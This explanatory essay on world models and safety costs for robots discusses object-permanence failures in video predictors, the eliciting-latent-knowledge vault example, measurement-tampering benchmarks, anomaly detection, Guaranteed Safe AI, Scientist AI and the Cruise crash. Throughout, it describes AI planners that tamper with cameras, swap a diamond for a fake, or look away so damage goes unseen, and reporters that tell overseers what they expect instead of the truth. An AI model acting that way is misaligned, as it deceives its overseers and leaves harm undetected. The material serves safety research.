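In the vase example, the robot avoids the short cut with the camera turned away as long as its predictions include at least about a sixth of the hidden breakages. A robot whose model matched ViT-g's 13 per cent for a stationary ball would take the short cut, while one whose model matched ViT-H's 41 per cent would avoid it. These rates are for balls, not breakages, so the comparison only shows the scale. It also makes ViT-H look safer than it would be, because a planner that compares many variants of the short cut would tend to pick one in which the vase has dropped out of the prediction.

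### Where the information gets lost

The encoder's latents still held information about the hidden ball. Xie and Alanwar trained a simple linear classifier on the latents for the closed box, and it identified the contents correctly in 91 to 100 per cent of cases for 3.5 seconds after the box closed. They trained another on the encoder's latents for the opened box and applied it to the predictor's output for the same region. It found a ball in 2 per cent of scenes after half a second and in none later.

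This result is less encouraging for a robot than it sounds, because the encoder processed the whole clip at once, including the frames in which the ball was still visible. V-JEPA 2-AC encodes each frame separately, and a single picture of a closed box doesn't show what is inside. The robot arm's planner would have to get that information from its predictor or from stored latents of earlier frames.

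With real hands, even the encoder retained little information about the object once it was hidden. Xie and Alanwar edited a coin onto open palms in recorded video. A classifier detected the coin from the hand's latents with 75 to 89 per cent accuracy while the palm was open, but only 56 to 59 per cent after the hand closed. Chance accuracy was 50 per cent.

### How far the result reaches

"Ball present" is a yes-or-no verdict, so a prediction can fail it and still contain something of the ball. Xie and Alanwar therefore also measured how far the prediction lies along the line from the version without the ball to the version with it:

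$$\alpha = \frac{\langle \hat z - z_{\text{absent}},\; z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rangle}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert^2}$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, and $\alpha$ is 0 for the version without the ball and 1 for the version with it. Half a second after the moving ball disappeared, ViT-H scored 0.43, the control without a ball 0.14, and a copy of the last view 0.87. After almost three seconds, ViT-H still scored 0.33. So ViT-H keeps a trace of the ball, but the trace is too weak to change the verdict.

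A new classifier trained directly on the predictor's output could use this trace to distinguish clips with a hidden ball from clips without one in at least 99 per cent of cases. A safety readout trained only on encoded camera images and then applied to rollouts may therefore miss information that the rollouts contain. Training the readout on predicted latents, with labels based on the hidden state in a simulator, seems worth trying. However, the experiment only tested whether a ball was present, not whether a broken vase and a whole one leave different traces.

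The result also depends on how much of the picture the predictor receives. In the main test, everything outside the strip stayed visible. When Xie and Alanwar also hid 90 per cent of the remaining picture, as in pretraining, ViT-H kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, while ViT-L and ViT-g still lost it within 0.3 seconds. Perhaps a predictor with plenty of visible surroundings fills a gap from its neighbours at the same instant and makes little use of the past. This would fit another test, in which showing the ball again at the end of the clip changed only the prediction for the last hidden moment, from 0.00 to 0.15. Xie and Alanwar treat the explanation as a hypothesis, because predictors they trained on simple scenes with the same kind of mask kept the ball for much longer.

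All the scenes came from one program that draws a ball moving along a row at one speed. Xie and Alanwar haven't run the two-version test on real video of objects passing out of sight. They also didn't test V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot planner, so the 0.27 seconds can't be treated as a property of that model, though its training gives little reason to expect a better memory.

### Two other kinds of video prediction

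Xie and Alanwar adapted the test to two models that don't predict latents in this way. VideoMAE reconstructs missing pixels instead of latents, but its larger version kept only the biggest ball, for 0.3 seconds. Reconstructing pixels is therefore not enough by itself to make a model retain hidden objects.

NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict1-4B predicts the next piece of compressed video from the pieces before it. Xie and Alanwar compared the probability it assigned to a ball in the opened box with the probability it assigned to one in a control, where the ball had left the picture. When the box had stayed in place, the probability was higher than in the control in 97 per cent of scenes after 1.07 seconds and in 87 per cent after 2.13 seconds. When the box had moved, the figures were 53 and 23 per cent.

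The choice of control matters here. Compared with a box that had never held a ball, Cosmos appeared to remember the ball in the moving box too, in at least 90 per cent of scenes. But it rated a ball in the box about as probable, or more so, when the ball had visibly left the picture. It expected a ball somewhere in the scene, not in the box. A safety test with only the easier control would have passed a model that can't tell whether the robot is carrying the glass or has left it behind. (The clips had a lower resolution than those Cosmos learned from, which may have hurt it.)

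### Training the predictor on boxes

For the repair, Xie and Alanwar froze the encoder and trained ViT-H's predictor for only 3,000 steps on rendered scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. The share of scenes in which the model predicted a ball in the opened moving box rose from 0.05 to 1.00, and the controls stayed at zero. The test scenes came from the same program as the training scenes, so a perfect score is unsurprising. With backgrounds from natural video, the share was still 0.85 to 0.97.

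The predictor may have learned something closer to a fixed assumption than to tracking. When the end of a clip showed that the ball was gone, the trained predictor still placed it in the hidden strip in 65 to 100 per cent of scenes for 1.6 seconds. In an attempt with real hands, a predictor learned to predict a coin in any hand that had held one, even if somebody had removed the coin before the hand closed. Training the encoder as well, with examples of removed coins, corrected this on a handful of held-out clips. For a safety cost, such an assumption can be as harmful as forgetting, because a predictor that always places the vase where it was will do so even after the robot has knocked it off the table.

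Xie and Alanwar also ran IntPhys-2019, a benchmark of paired clips, one physically possible and the other impossible. A model gets a pair right if its prediction error is higher for the impossible clip. The box training raised ViT-H's score from 84.2 to 93.3 per cent, but so did training without the exercise of predicting the box's contents.

| Training of ViT-H's predictor | IntPhys-2019 | Ball predicted in the opened box |
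|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released version | 84.2% | 0–17% |
| Scenes with boxes, contents to be predicted | 93.3% | 100% |
| Same scenes, without that exercise | 94.3% | 0–30% |
| Scenes in which nothing moves | 93.8% | 0–30% |
| Scenes in which objects jump to random places in every frame | 88.7% | 0–30% |

Even the scenes with randomly jumping objects raised the score, so part of the gain must come from adapting to rendered images. The ranking of the last three rows also changes if surprise is computed another way. An engineer who chose a predictor by its IntPhys score could therefore end up with one that loses track of whatever the robot puts into a box.

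### Events that stop when the camera turns away

Most harm is a change, so a safety cost depends on predicting what happens to an object out of view as well as that it still exists. If a robot knocks over a vase out of view, but the rollout keeps the vase as the camera last showed it, the predicted vase is still whole and adds no cost. The result is the same as if the predictor had omitted the vase.

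Researchers have mostly studied this with video generators, which produce a clip from a starting image plus either a description or a camera path. Agents that plan with a world model usually infer a state and keep updating it. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that in a general video model, the state may exist only implicitly, spread over the whole sequence of frames.

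*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) tested video models on 225 tasks in which something changes while it is hidden. For example, water runs into a glass while cardboard blocks the view, the light goes out or the camera turns away. The glass should be fuller when it comes back into view. Every model succeeded in fewer than 10 per cent of tasks. Google's Veo 3 reached 8.7 per cent, and Genie 3, a model with a steerable camera, reached zero. Averaged over Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro, the process moved forward in 84.6 per cent of videos when it stayed in view and in 17.4 per cent when it was hidden. So these models can usually depict the process when it is in view, but they usually don't continue it while it is hidden.

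Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, found the same pattern in 9,600 videos from 23 models. In one scene, a cat is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away. When the camera turns back, the cat is often still on the floor. They scored the final state only in videos where the object returned clearly enough to judge, so a video in which the camera never turned didn't count as a failure of memory. Larger models were no better. Among the Wan models, the score for the returning object's state fell from 0.66 with 1.3 billion parameters to 0.62 with 14 billion. The failures were concentrated in changes that happen in place, which would include a vase cracking where it stands, rather than in movements from one place to another.

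*MemoBench* (2026), a benchmark in which objects disappear and reappear, likewise found that none of ten models reliably retained them. The finding is fairly solid because these benchmarks agree, though other AI models did much of the scoring. *World Observer* (2026) objects that such judges rate whether a reappearance looks natural, which doesn't verify where the object moved while out of view. Lu and colleagues did check their automatic scores against 2,547 human verdicts. It is less certain how much the finding applies to robots. A video generator follows a written prompt and may have learned from footage in which the camera pans across motionless scenes, whereas a robot's model gets the actual motor commands and trains on their results.

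Some of the forgetting may come from the software that runs the networks rather than from the networks themselves. Lin (2026), in *Persistent Computational State*, argues that this software discards a video model's internal state after each request, on the assumption that it can be recomputed, and that this explains the lost scenes for an important class of models. If so, keeping that state would be much cheaper than retraining. Robot engineers can make the same mistake by building a planner that starts every search from the current image alone, which discards what the earlier images showed, however good the network's memory is.

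### Adding a memory

One remedy is to store past views and consult them when the camera returns. This helps with furniture, but Ma and colleagues found that models with such memories were even more biased towards motionless scenes. A stored view shows the vase as it was before the robot passed, so the planner would have apparent evidence that the vase is whole. That seems worse than having no evidence if a designer has set the filter to be cautious about missing information.

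*LiveWorld* (2026) stores the unchanging background as a three-dimensional scene and separately updates the active things in it, whether or not the camera shows them. When the camera returns, the program renders their updated state. Such a system would have to treat the vase as something that can change and simulate the robot's contact with it. *World Observer* notes that explicit approaches need a structured model of each object, while approaches that let a network generate the hidden events can drift towards events that are plausible but wrong.

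Its remedy is to generate a panoramic video alongside the ordinary view, so that events outside the ordinary view still appear in the model's output. This changes the training target, which was the source of the problem with next-image prediction. A robotics group could do something similar by placing extra cameras around the training room, much as Kim and colleagues used an infrared camera only in training. The robot would still have to infer the hidden events from its own camera and movements, but training would encourage the model to represent them.

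Training on suitable scenes also helps video generators. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 150 programs that produce scenes about hidden or solid objects. In one, two marked boxes close over different objects, swap places and open again. The model gets the first half of the clip and has to generate the second. After training on these scenes, their model ranked first among the four models that continue a video and third among all 14 in blind comparisons by 20 people. The test scenes were new but came from the same 150 programs, so the ranking shows that such training works on familiar kinds of scene, but not whether it works in a real kitchen. The raters also compared whole clips, so they could prefer a clip that had the wrong object in the box.

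### Rollouts that go wrong without looking wrong

Rollouts can contain errors other than forgetting. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, warns that accurate prediction does not by itself make a world model safe, because errors at any stage can carry through into decisions. *MEND* (2026) found that in rollouts of latents, a few cells account for a disproportionate share of the error, and that the error grows with rollout length. The average error can therefore be low even when the error is large in the few cells that contain the vase.

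Hansen and Wang call a rollout a hallucination if it looks plausible but has come apart from reality. They trained their model on simulated control tasks and found three kinds, which would affect a safety cost in different ways:

- The encoder and decoder may replace an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one. Given a new maze, the model drew the ball and goal correctly but used the walls of a maze from its training data. A collision cost would then apply to the wrong walls.
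- The prediction may hardly depend on the action. Every plan then gets nearly the same predicted damage, which cancels out when the planner compares them. In the living room, the planner would take the short cut in full view, as it would with no safety cost.
- Over a longer rollout, impossible events may appear, such as a ball that jumps back into play after a goal in the game Pong. If a broken vase became whole again in this way, a cost computed on the last latent would miss the damage, though one that takes the worst moment of the run would not.

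Hansen and Wang attribute all three mainly to gaps in the training data, and they propose warning signals that need no labels. One decodes a predicted latent into an image, re-encodes the image and measures how far the result is from the original latent. Another runs the prediction several times with different random noise and measures the spread. A third tracks how much the prediction shifts while the model is still refining it. Each signal's correlation with actual rollout error had a magnitude of about 0.80 on 9,000 held-out sequences.

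These signals may well not reveal that the latent has lost a vase that is out of view. A latent of a bare wall decodes into an ordinary picture, encoding that picture gives back much the same latent, and repeated predictions would agree on the wall. Hansen and Wang's measure of error wouldn't reveal the loss either, because it compares predicted images with recorded ones, and the recorded image would also show only the wall. They say they have not tested robot data with partial observability.

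They also used one of the signals to choose which new data to collect, carrying out the actions whose results the model predicted worst. With 50 such recordings per task, the model's planning score on new tasks rose from 0.28 to 0.33, compared with 0.36 for recordings of expert behaviour. For hidden damage, the same method would mean knocking over vases that are out of view and then looking at them. This is easy in a simulator but expensive elsewhere.

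Cao and Bansal's filter gets more cautious as recent prediction errors grow, and does not depend on such signals from inside the model. In one of their simulations, an arm carries a globe to a shelf past a vase. An ordinary filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover, because the world model had predicted too mild an outcome. Cao and Bansal's filter intervened earlier and saved the vase.

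The radius within which this filter looks for the worst safety value depends on the recent errors and on a number $\alpha_t$ that changes at every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and a lower $\alpha_t$ gives a larger radius. With Cao and Bansal's settings, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, an error outside the radius lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and an error inside raises it by 0.01. These changes balance when one error in five falls outside the radius. A fixed maximum stops the radius from growing so large that the filter considers latents that correspond to nothing real.

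Cao and Bansal compared their filter with earlier ones, including UNISafe, which warns when its predictors disagree. When the simulated car reached the slippery patch, the predictors agreed but were all wrong, so UNISafe gave no warning. In a test on a physical arm that tips a tomato into a bin, they delayed the camera images by ten frames, or about two-thirds of a second. The best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as theirs.

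As with the overheating wax, Cao and Bansal's filter detects an error only when an image contradicts the prediction. In a Dreamer model, the new latent depends on both the image and the prediction. If the prediction no longer includes the vase and the image shows a wall, the new latent also omits the vase, so the two latents match. The measured error and the radius therefore stay small until the camera next points at the side table.

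## A vault with a camera: reading hidden harm out of a model

Suppose now that the predictor does keep track of the vase, so that even while the camera points at the wall, the predicted latents contain enough information to tell a broken vase from a whole one. The safety cost can still miss the breakage if people labeled the readout's training data by watching video. The readout may then have learned to predict what a person watching the video would say, and on the short cut with the camera turned away, that person would say that nothing broke.

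In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) worked through this problem for an imaginary vault. They were at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety.

### The diamond and the reporter

In their story, an AI system controls a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. Its predictor takes the camera's video so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record next. People judge some of these predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video scores well. LeCun's guardrail costs would steer a planner in much the same way, except that the planner would look for a low cost instead of a high score.

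Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look fine. A predictor that gets this video right must represent, in some form, the fact that the camera will stop showing what is really in the room. To use that information, Christiano and colleagues attach a *reporter* to the predictor's internal computation and train it to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of getting the reporter to answer according to what the predictor represents. A safety classifier on a latent is a reporter for a single yes-or-no question.

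The argument that the predictor must contain the hidden fact is stronger for the vault than for the vase. Tampering with the camera changes what produces the video, so a predictor that ignored it would usually predict the wrong video. But a vase that breaks outside the frame doesn't change the video, so a predictor can be accurate without representing the break. Engineers who build a household robot therefore have to check that the latent contains information about the vase before working out how to read it out.

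### Two reporters that agree on every label

The obvious way to train the reporter is to ask it about situations that people can judge confidently, including clumsy attempts at tampering, and hope it also answers correctly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce.

The *direct translator* converts the predictor's own variables into the ones people use. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports its location. The *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions to predict what a person would conclude, and reports that conclusion. Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

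| What happens | Labelled in training? | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | Yes | No | No | No |
| A thief is seen taping a photo of the diamond over the lens, then takes the diamond | Yes | No | No | No |
| The system swaps the diamond for a fake by steps nobody can follow | No | No | No | Yes |
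| The system lowers the diamond into a hidden safe in the vault's floor | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The taped photo is useful training data because it rules out a cruder readout that only checks whether the picture contains a diamond. It doesn't rule out the human simulator, since a person who had watched the thief tape up the photo would not be fooled by it. The reporters give different answers only for the swap and the hidden safe, and neither case is labeled. A planner that relies on the human simulator will choose the swap whenever that is easier than stopping the thief, and it will reject the plan that moves the diamond somewhere safer.

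Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator in training. Suppose the training data hold 1,000 clips and the labellers overlooked a theft in ten of them. The direct translator's answers differ from those ten labels, while the human simulator's answers match all 1,000. Better labels favour the direct translator. If somebody goes into the vault after 20 runs that ended in a perfect swap and writes down what is there, the human simulator gets all 20 wrong.

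For a household robot, this second kind of data is fairly easy to collect. A person can let the robot look away on the short cut, then walk over and see whether the vase is broken. Kim and colleagues did something similar when they used an infrared camera to label the overheating wax. Labels like these will probably be enough for vases and pans, if somebody has thought of the hazard. Christiano and colleagues, however, are worried about machines whose plans nobody can check afterwards.

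### Three attempts at better labels

The method is a game in which one side proposes a training strategy and the other looks for a conceivable case in which it fails. One plausible case is enough to reject the strategy, so the results show what could go wrong but not how often it would.

In one strategy, a person operates the vault and tries to fool human observers, and the operator provides the labels. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will miss it, so a reporter that simulates this observer gets the label wrong. But a reporter could simulate a very thorough person who checks all hundred flaws. It would match the labels and still miss an attack that relies on physics no person understands.

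People could also learn more physics, perhaps with the help of AI assistants. Christiano and colleagues object that training a network to predict video may take much less computation than teaching people everything the network has learned. The vault's AI could then exploit facts that the best human explanation doesn't yet cover.

In a more speculative strategy, *imitative generalisation*, a program searches for the changes to people's picture of the world that would let them predict the video best. But the best picture may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", and people who adopted it could no longer say whether the diamond was safe. Christiano and colleagues call this *ontology mismatch*. A robot's latent has a milder version of this problem, because none of its thousands of numbers is labelled "vase".

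In 2021, researchers at the Alignment Research Center hoped for significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. *ELK prize results* reports that the organisation's contest in early 2022 received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, but that most of the proposals explored approaches the organisation had already considered.

### Four datasets of tampered measurements

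In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, made part of the problem testable. They used language models, so their vault is a Python list that at first contains an object called Diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few commands that may change the list. Three measurements then check the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

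In one example, the robber removes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness stays behind, and the protector has rewritten the other two checks so that they always give the value expected for a diamond. All three measurements are positive even though the vault holds no diamond, which Roger and colleagues call a *fake positive*. In a *real positive*, the measurements are positive and the diamond is there.

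The training data consist of 5,000 trusted examples, whose measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted examples, which have no label showing the detector whether their measurements are right. Of the untrusted examples, 40 per cent are real positives, 10 per cent are fake positives, 35 per cent have only negative measurements, and 15 per cent have measurements that contradict each other. A classifier that predicts "diamond" whenever all three measurements are positive is therefore right about 90 per cent of the untrusted examples but wrong about every fake positive.

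Roger and colleagues score each detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect detector yields 1. As an upper bound, they train another classifier on the true labels, which the detectors never receive. Computing AUROC does not require a threshold, so engineers would still have to choose one before using even a high-scoring detector as a safety filter.

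The method that did best on most of the datasets starts from the examples with contradictory measurements. If the vault's description mentions a diamond but nothing in it shines like one, something has interfered. Roger and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the language model's internal numbers to distinguish these examples from the trusted ones. They then applied it to examples with only positive measurements, hoping that successful tampering would produce internal numbers similar to those from failed tampering.

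| Dataset | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code that guards a diamond | Shine, hardness, printed description | Four methods clearly beat the simple ones |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Three checks by an auditor | Tampering classifier best, but far below the upper bound |
| Texts edited according to a list of conditions | Three questions about the edited text | Tampering classifier best, but well below the upper bound |
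| Computer programs | Whether each test passes | No method did much better than the simple ones |

The simple methods train either on the trusted examples alone or on the measurements as they stand. In discussing the diamond code results, Roger and colleagues write that no method comes close to the upper bound, but in their summary table four methods do. On the stories, some classifiers trained on the trusted examples scored below 0.5, which means they tended to rank fakes above real successes. The programs were hard because even the language model's predictions of the test results were poor.

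A companion post on the LessWrong forum, *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, explains why tampering might be easier to detect than hidden facts in general. An AI that hacks only one of two cameras leaves footage that does not match. Poor attempts at tampering thus tend to leave evidence that poor attempts at honest work mostly do not. Similarly, a robot that turns its camera away from the vase slightly too late records the vase starting to tip, and a classifier trained on such runs might also respond to runs in which the robot turned the camera in time.

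Nobody has shown that it would. Roger and colleagues also wrote the tampering into their data by hand instead of training a system until it tampered, and their language models had at most 7 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. A reader who reviewed the post thought nobody could build measurements robust enough to use the method for most important tasks. The same reader was disappointed that the paper had only two citations.

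### Detectors and proofs since then

Work since 2023 has made the difficulty clearer but has not produced a reliable detector. Some of it tests an idea that predates the benchmark, from the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. On training videos without tampering, the predicted video shows a diamond because the diamond is there. The proposal is to find this normal reason inside the predictor and test whether it still applies to each new input. If the video shows a diamond for some other reason, the system raises an alarm, and nobody has to identify that reason.

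Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many such detectors on language models with built-in quirks. The detectors compared the models' internal features on new inputs with those on the training data. Some distinguished unusual cases well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think the technique may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but not for high-stakes ones. In a home, harmless changes such as a new carpet are also unusual, and people would soon switch off a filter that stopped the robot whenever it encountered something new.

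*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model on labels from overseers of varying quality, along with an indication of how good the oversight is. In use, the model gets the indication for an ideal overseer. The hope is that it has learned how answers change as oversight improves and can continue the trend. The thorough person who checks all hundred flaws is a problem here too. That person is also at the end of the trend, and simulating them fits the training data as well as telling the truth does.

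Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two theorems about such cases in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, using the kind of causal diagram that Everitt and colleagues used for tampering. The paper calls a system honest if it gives the answer that is most probable under its own model of the world, and an *evaluation simulator* if it gives the answer its evaluator would consider most probable.

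If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the system can learn their pattern, every system that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. The ten overlooked thefts are such a case. The other theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Training may still produce the evaluation simulator, as long as the training method does not favor one system over another when they perform equally well. The paper's example is a model that learns to judge code from an engineer's labels. All the labels may be right, but some later programs contain bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the labels do not determine whether the model will report those bugs.

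The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training *may* go wrong but gives no probability, and Christiano and colleagues had already concluded as much because both reporters fit the data equally well. It also does not cover methods that use a network's internal computation to choose between reporters, so the tampering classifier and the anomaly detectors remain possible solutions. On the other hand, Friedl and colleagues set ontology mismatch aside by assuming that people and the AI use the same variables, so the real problem may be harder than the one in the theorem.

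Their definition of honesty also doesn't quite suit a safety cost. If there is a 0.4 chance that the vase broke, an honest reporter answers that it is whole, and the cost is zero. A planner needs the probability itself, for the same reason that a single median prediction was not enough.

### Guaranteed Safe AI: defining harm over states

Engineers could build a world model in which harm is defined from the start, instead of reading harm out of a network afterwards. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose this for AI systems in general. In their design, a world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

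The specification is a statement about the states of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to cover variables that nobody observes, and even hypothetical ones, such as how a group of wise people would judge an outcome. If "the vase is broken" is a variable in the model, turning the camera to the wall does not change it, and the planner gains nothing by looking away. (Rewards computed from beliefs rely on the same idea.)

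How the word "broken" is connected to a variable depends on how ambitious the specification is. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a complete account of what people might want. At level 3, engineers write out a few limited properties by hand, and the connection holds because they chose the variables themselves. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula, but it uses neural networks for what the paper calls "learned bindings of certain human concepts to real physical states". Such a network is another readout. If it learned "broken" from people's labels on video, it may have become a human simulator, and the verifier would then prove only that nobody will see a broken vase.

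Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that extracting beliefs from a black-box model is difficult, that "harm" is vague at the edges, and that a convenient stand-in for harm can fail once a system optimises against it. One of their answers is to prefer world models that people can inspect. Their scale for world models, from 0 to 5, places a trained black-box simulator at level 1 and models fully audited by human experts at level 3. They also suggest using several specifications at once and having AI systems look for cases where two candidates disagree. Applied to the reporters, this search would find the swapped diamond, but somebody would still have to know which answer is right.

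A proof about the vase also needs a starting point, because the safety of the short cut depends on where the vase is now, and the camera may not show that. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly point out that even a perfect model of physics isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that have to be inferred from data. The robot's inferred facts make up its belief state, and the guarantee can fail if they are wrong.

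They would include the model's own unreliability in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and the verifier has proved a plan of $n$ steps safe, then the plan is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With one error in 10,000 steps, this comes to about 90 per cent for 1,000 steps. At V-JEPA 2-AC's four frames per second, 1,000 steps last a little over four minutes. A useful guarantee for a day of housework would need a far more accurate model, or one whose errors matter less.

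The proposal also includes sensors that provably reveal failure or tampering. These sensors help if somebody opens the camera or alters its signal. They would probably not help against a picture held in front of the lens or a robot that turns its head, because the camera is working as specified in both cases.

One objection is that the world is too complex to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a machine able to carry out intricate dangerous plans must itself have an accurate model, so accurate models must be possible. This is reasonable for the catastrophes they have in mind, but less convincing for a clumsy robot, which can break a vase behind it without having an accurate model. Their household-robot example requires that no harm come to people and includes the layouts of homes in the world model, but it does not define harm or explain how the robot would determine what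 it cannot see.

### Scientist AI: weighing explanations of what happened

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that explains the world instead of acting in it. When used as a guardrail for another AI, it estimates the probability that a proposed action will lead to harm, and blocks the action if this probability is above a set threshold.

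Bengio is also one of the authors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, where he and his co-authors describe a related approach from his earlier work. A neural network learns to assign probabilities to many theories $T$ of how the observed data $D$ came about, including theories that spell out causes. The probability of harm from an action $a$ is then an average over the theories:

$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_T \Pr(T \mid D)\, \Pr(\text{harm} \mid a, T)$$

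This suits a hidden vase well, because a picture of a wall leaves the estimate at 0.5, as it does with a belief state. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest connecting theories with words by favouring theories that a program can translate into ordinary language and back with little loss. A person could then read a theory's claims about the vase and check whether "broken" has the meaning they intend.

Averaging may also ease the problem of the two reporters, because the system does not have to choose one. Suppose it gives equal weight to two readings of "harm", one that the vase is in pieces and the other that a person could see pieces on the video. For the short cut with the camera turned away, the first reading gives a probability of 0.5 and the second gives 0. The average is 0.25, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 blocks the plan. Bengio and colleagues have something like this in mind when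 they write that the guardrail can choose the safest option if some interpretations of a policy suggest harm.

A single bad label can remove this protection if the system treats labels as direct reports of whether harm occurred. Suppose the vase in a training clip clearly broke out of view, judging by everything else the model has learned, but the labeller wrote "no harm". With a labelling error rate of 5 per cent under either reading, this label is 19 times as likely under the visible-pieces reading as under the true one. The weight of the true reading falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the estimated probability of harm falls to 0.025, so the guardrail lets the plan through. If the system instead treats the label as evidence of what a person concluded from the video, the clip favours neither reading and the plan stays blocked.

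Friedl and colleagues state in passing that their results also apply to Scientist AI, although it is not an agent. They do not analyze a guardrail that considers several readings at once. Their theorem is about training that ends in one way of answering, so it seems to be a problem for such a guardrail mainly if the training data or the starting weights push the probability of the true reading close to zero. Ontology mismatch is the more serious problem, because the theory that best predicts the images may not translate into a sentence about vases, and favoring theories that do translate may reduce accuracy.

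Bengio and colleagues add a rule for unfamiliar situations. If a question rests on a premise to which the system assigns almost no probability, the answer becomes unreliable, and the guardrail can reject the action outright. But a glass that falls behind the shelf would not trigger this rule if none of the theories has a variable for whether the glass shattered. The premise would be ordinary, and the estimated probability of harm would be too low.

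## Road vehicles: a person lost from view and planning for hidden traffic

A self-driving car's software can lose track of a pedestrian even though it has a category for pedestrians. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise hit a woman in San Francisco, stopped briefly and then drove on with her underneath.

The fullest public account is in Cruise's (2024) filing to California's utilities regulator. It includes a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which examined the taxi's recorded data. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre for technology law, warns that the annex is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Both are reasons for caution about Exponent's view that the taxi may have been unable to avoid hitting her. Exponent's account of what happened afterwards is easier to trust because it reflects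 badly on Cruise, which commissioned the investigation.

### The crash in San Francisco

The woman entered a crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the taxi's lane and paused in the next one. The taxi had been tracking her for about 35 seconds when a Nissan with a human driver struck her and threw her into the taxi's path. The table gives approximate times in seconds, counted from when the taxi hit her.

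| Time | Event | Response of the taxi's software |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph | Predicts that neither she nor the Nissan will enter the taxi's lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in front of the taxi | Detects an object but does not track it accurately |
| −0.25 | The taxi is about to hit her | Brakes and steers right because something occupies the space ahead |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph | Detects a collision and classifies it as a side impact |
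| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop | Starts to pull over |
| 1.83 | The taxi moves off with her underneath | Continues to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | Her body resists the motion | Traction control responds |
| 5.8 | One rear wheel has turned differently from the others | Registers a fault and orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) | None |

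The decisive error was that the software classified the collision as a side impact. To locate an impact, it used the last tracked positions of nearby objects. Just before the collision, the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the tracked position was wrong. The taxi would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but it was programmed to pull over in the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop.

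Most of her body was therefore hidden from the lidar at the critical moment, but the wide-angle left camera showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. According to Exponent, the software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The evidence was in the camera image and was lost at a later stage, much as the maze encoder dropped the block. The uneven rotation of the wheels was also evidence, and it eventually caused the taxi to stop, but only because the software treated it as a vehicle fault.

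The taxi also failed to use what it had registered earlier. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the software in essence forgot the pedestrian after the Nissan hit her, and then forgot that the taxi had just run over someone. Better recognition of people would not have been enough, because the software lacked her position. Exponent notes that after a collision it already treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian.

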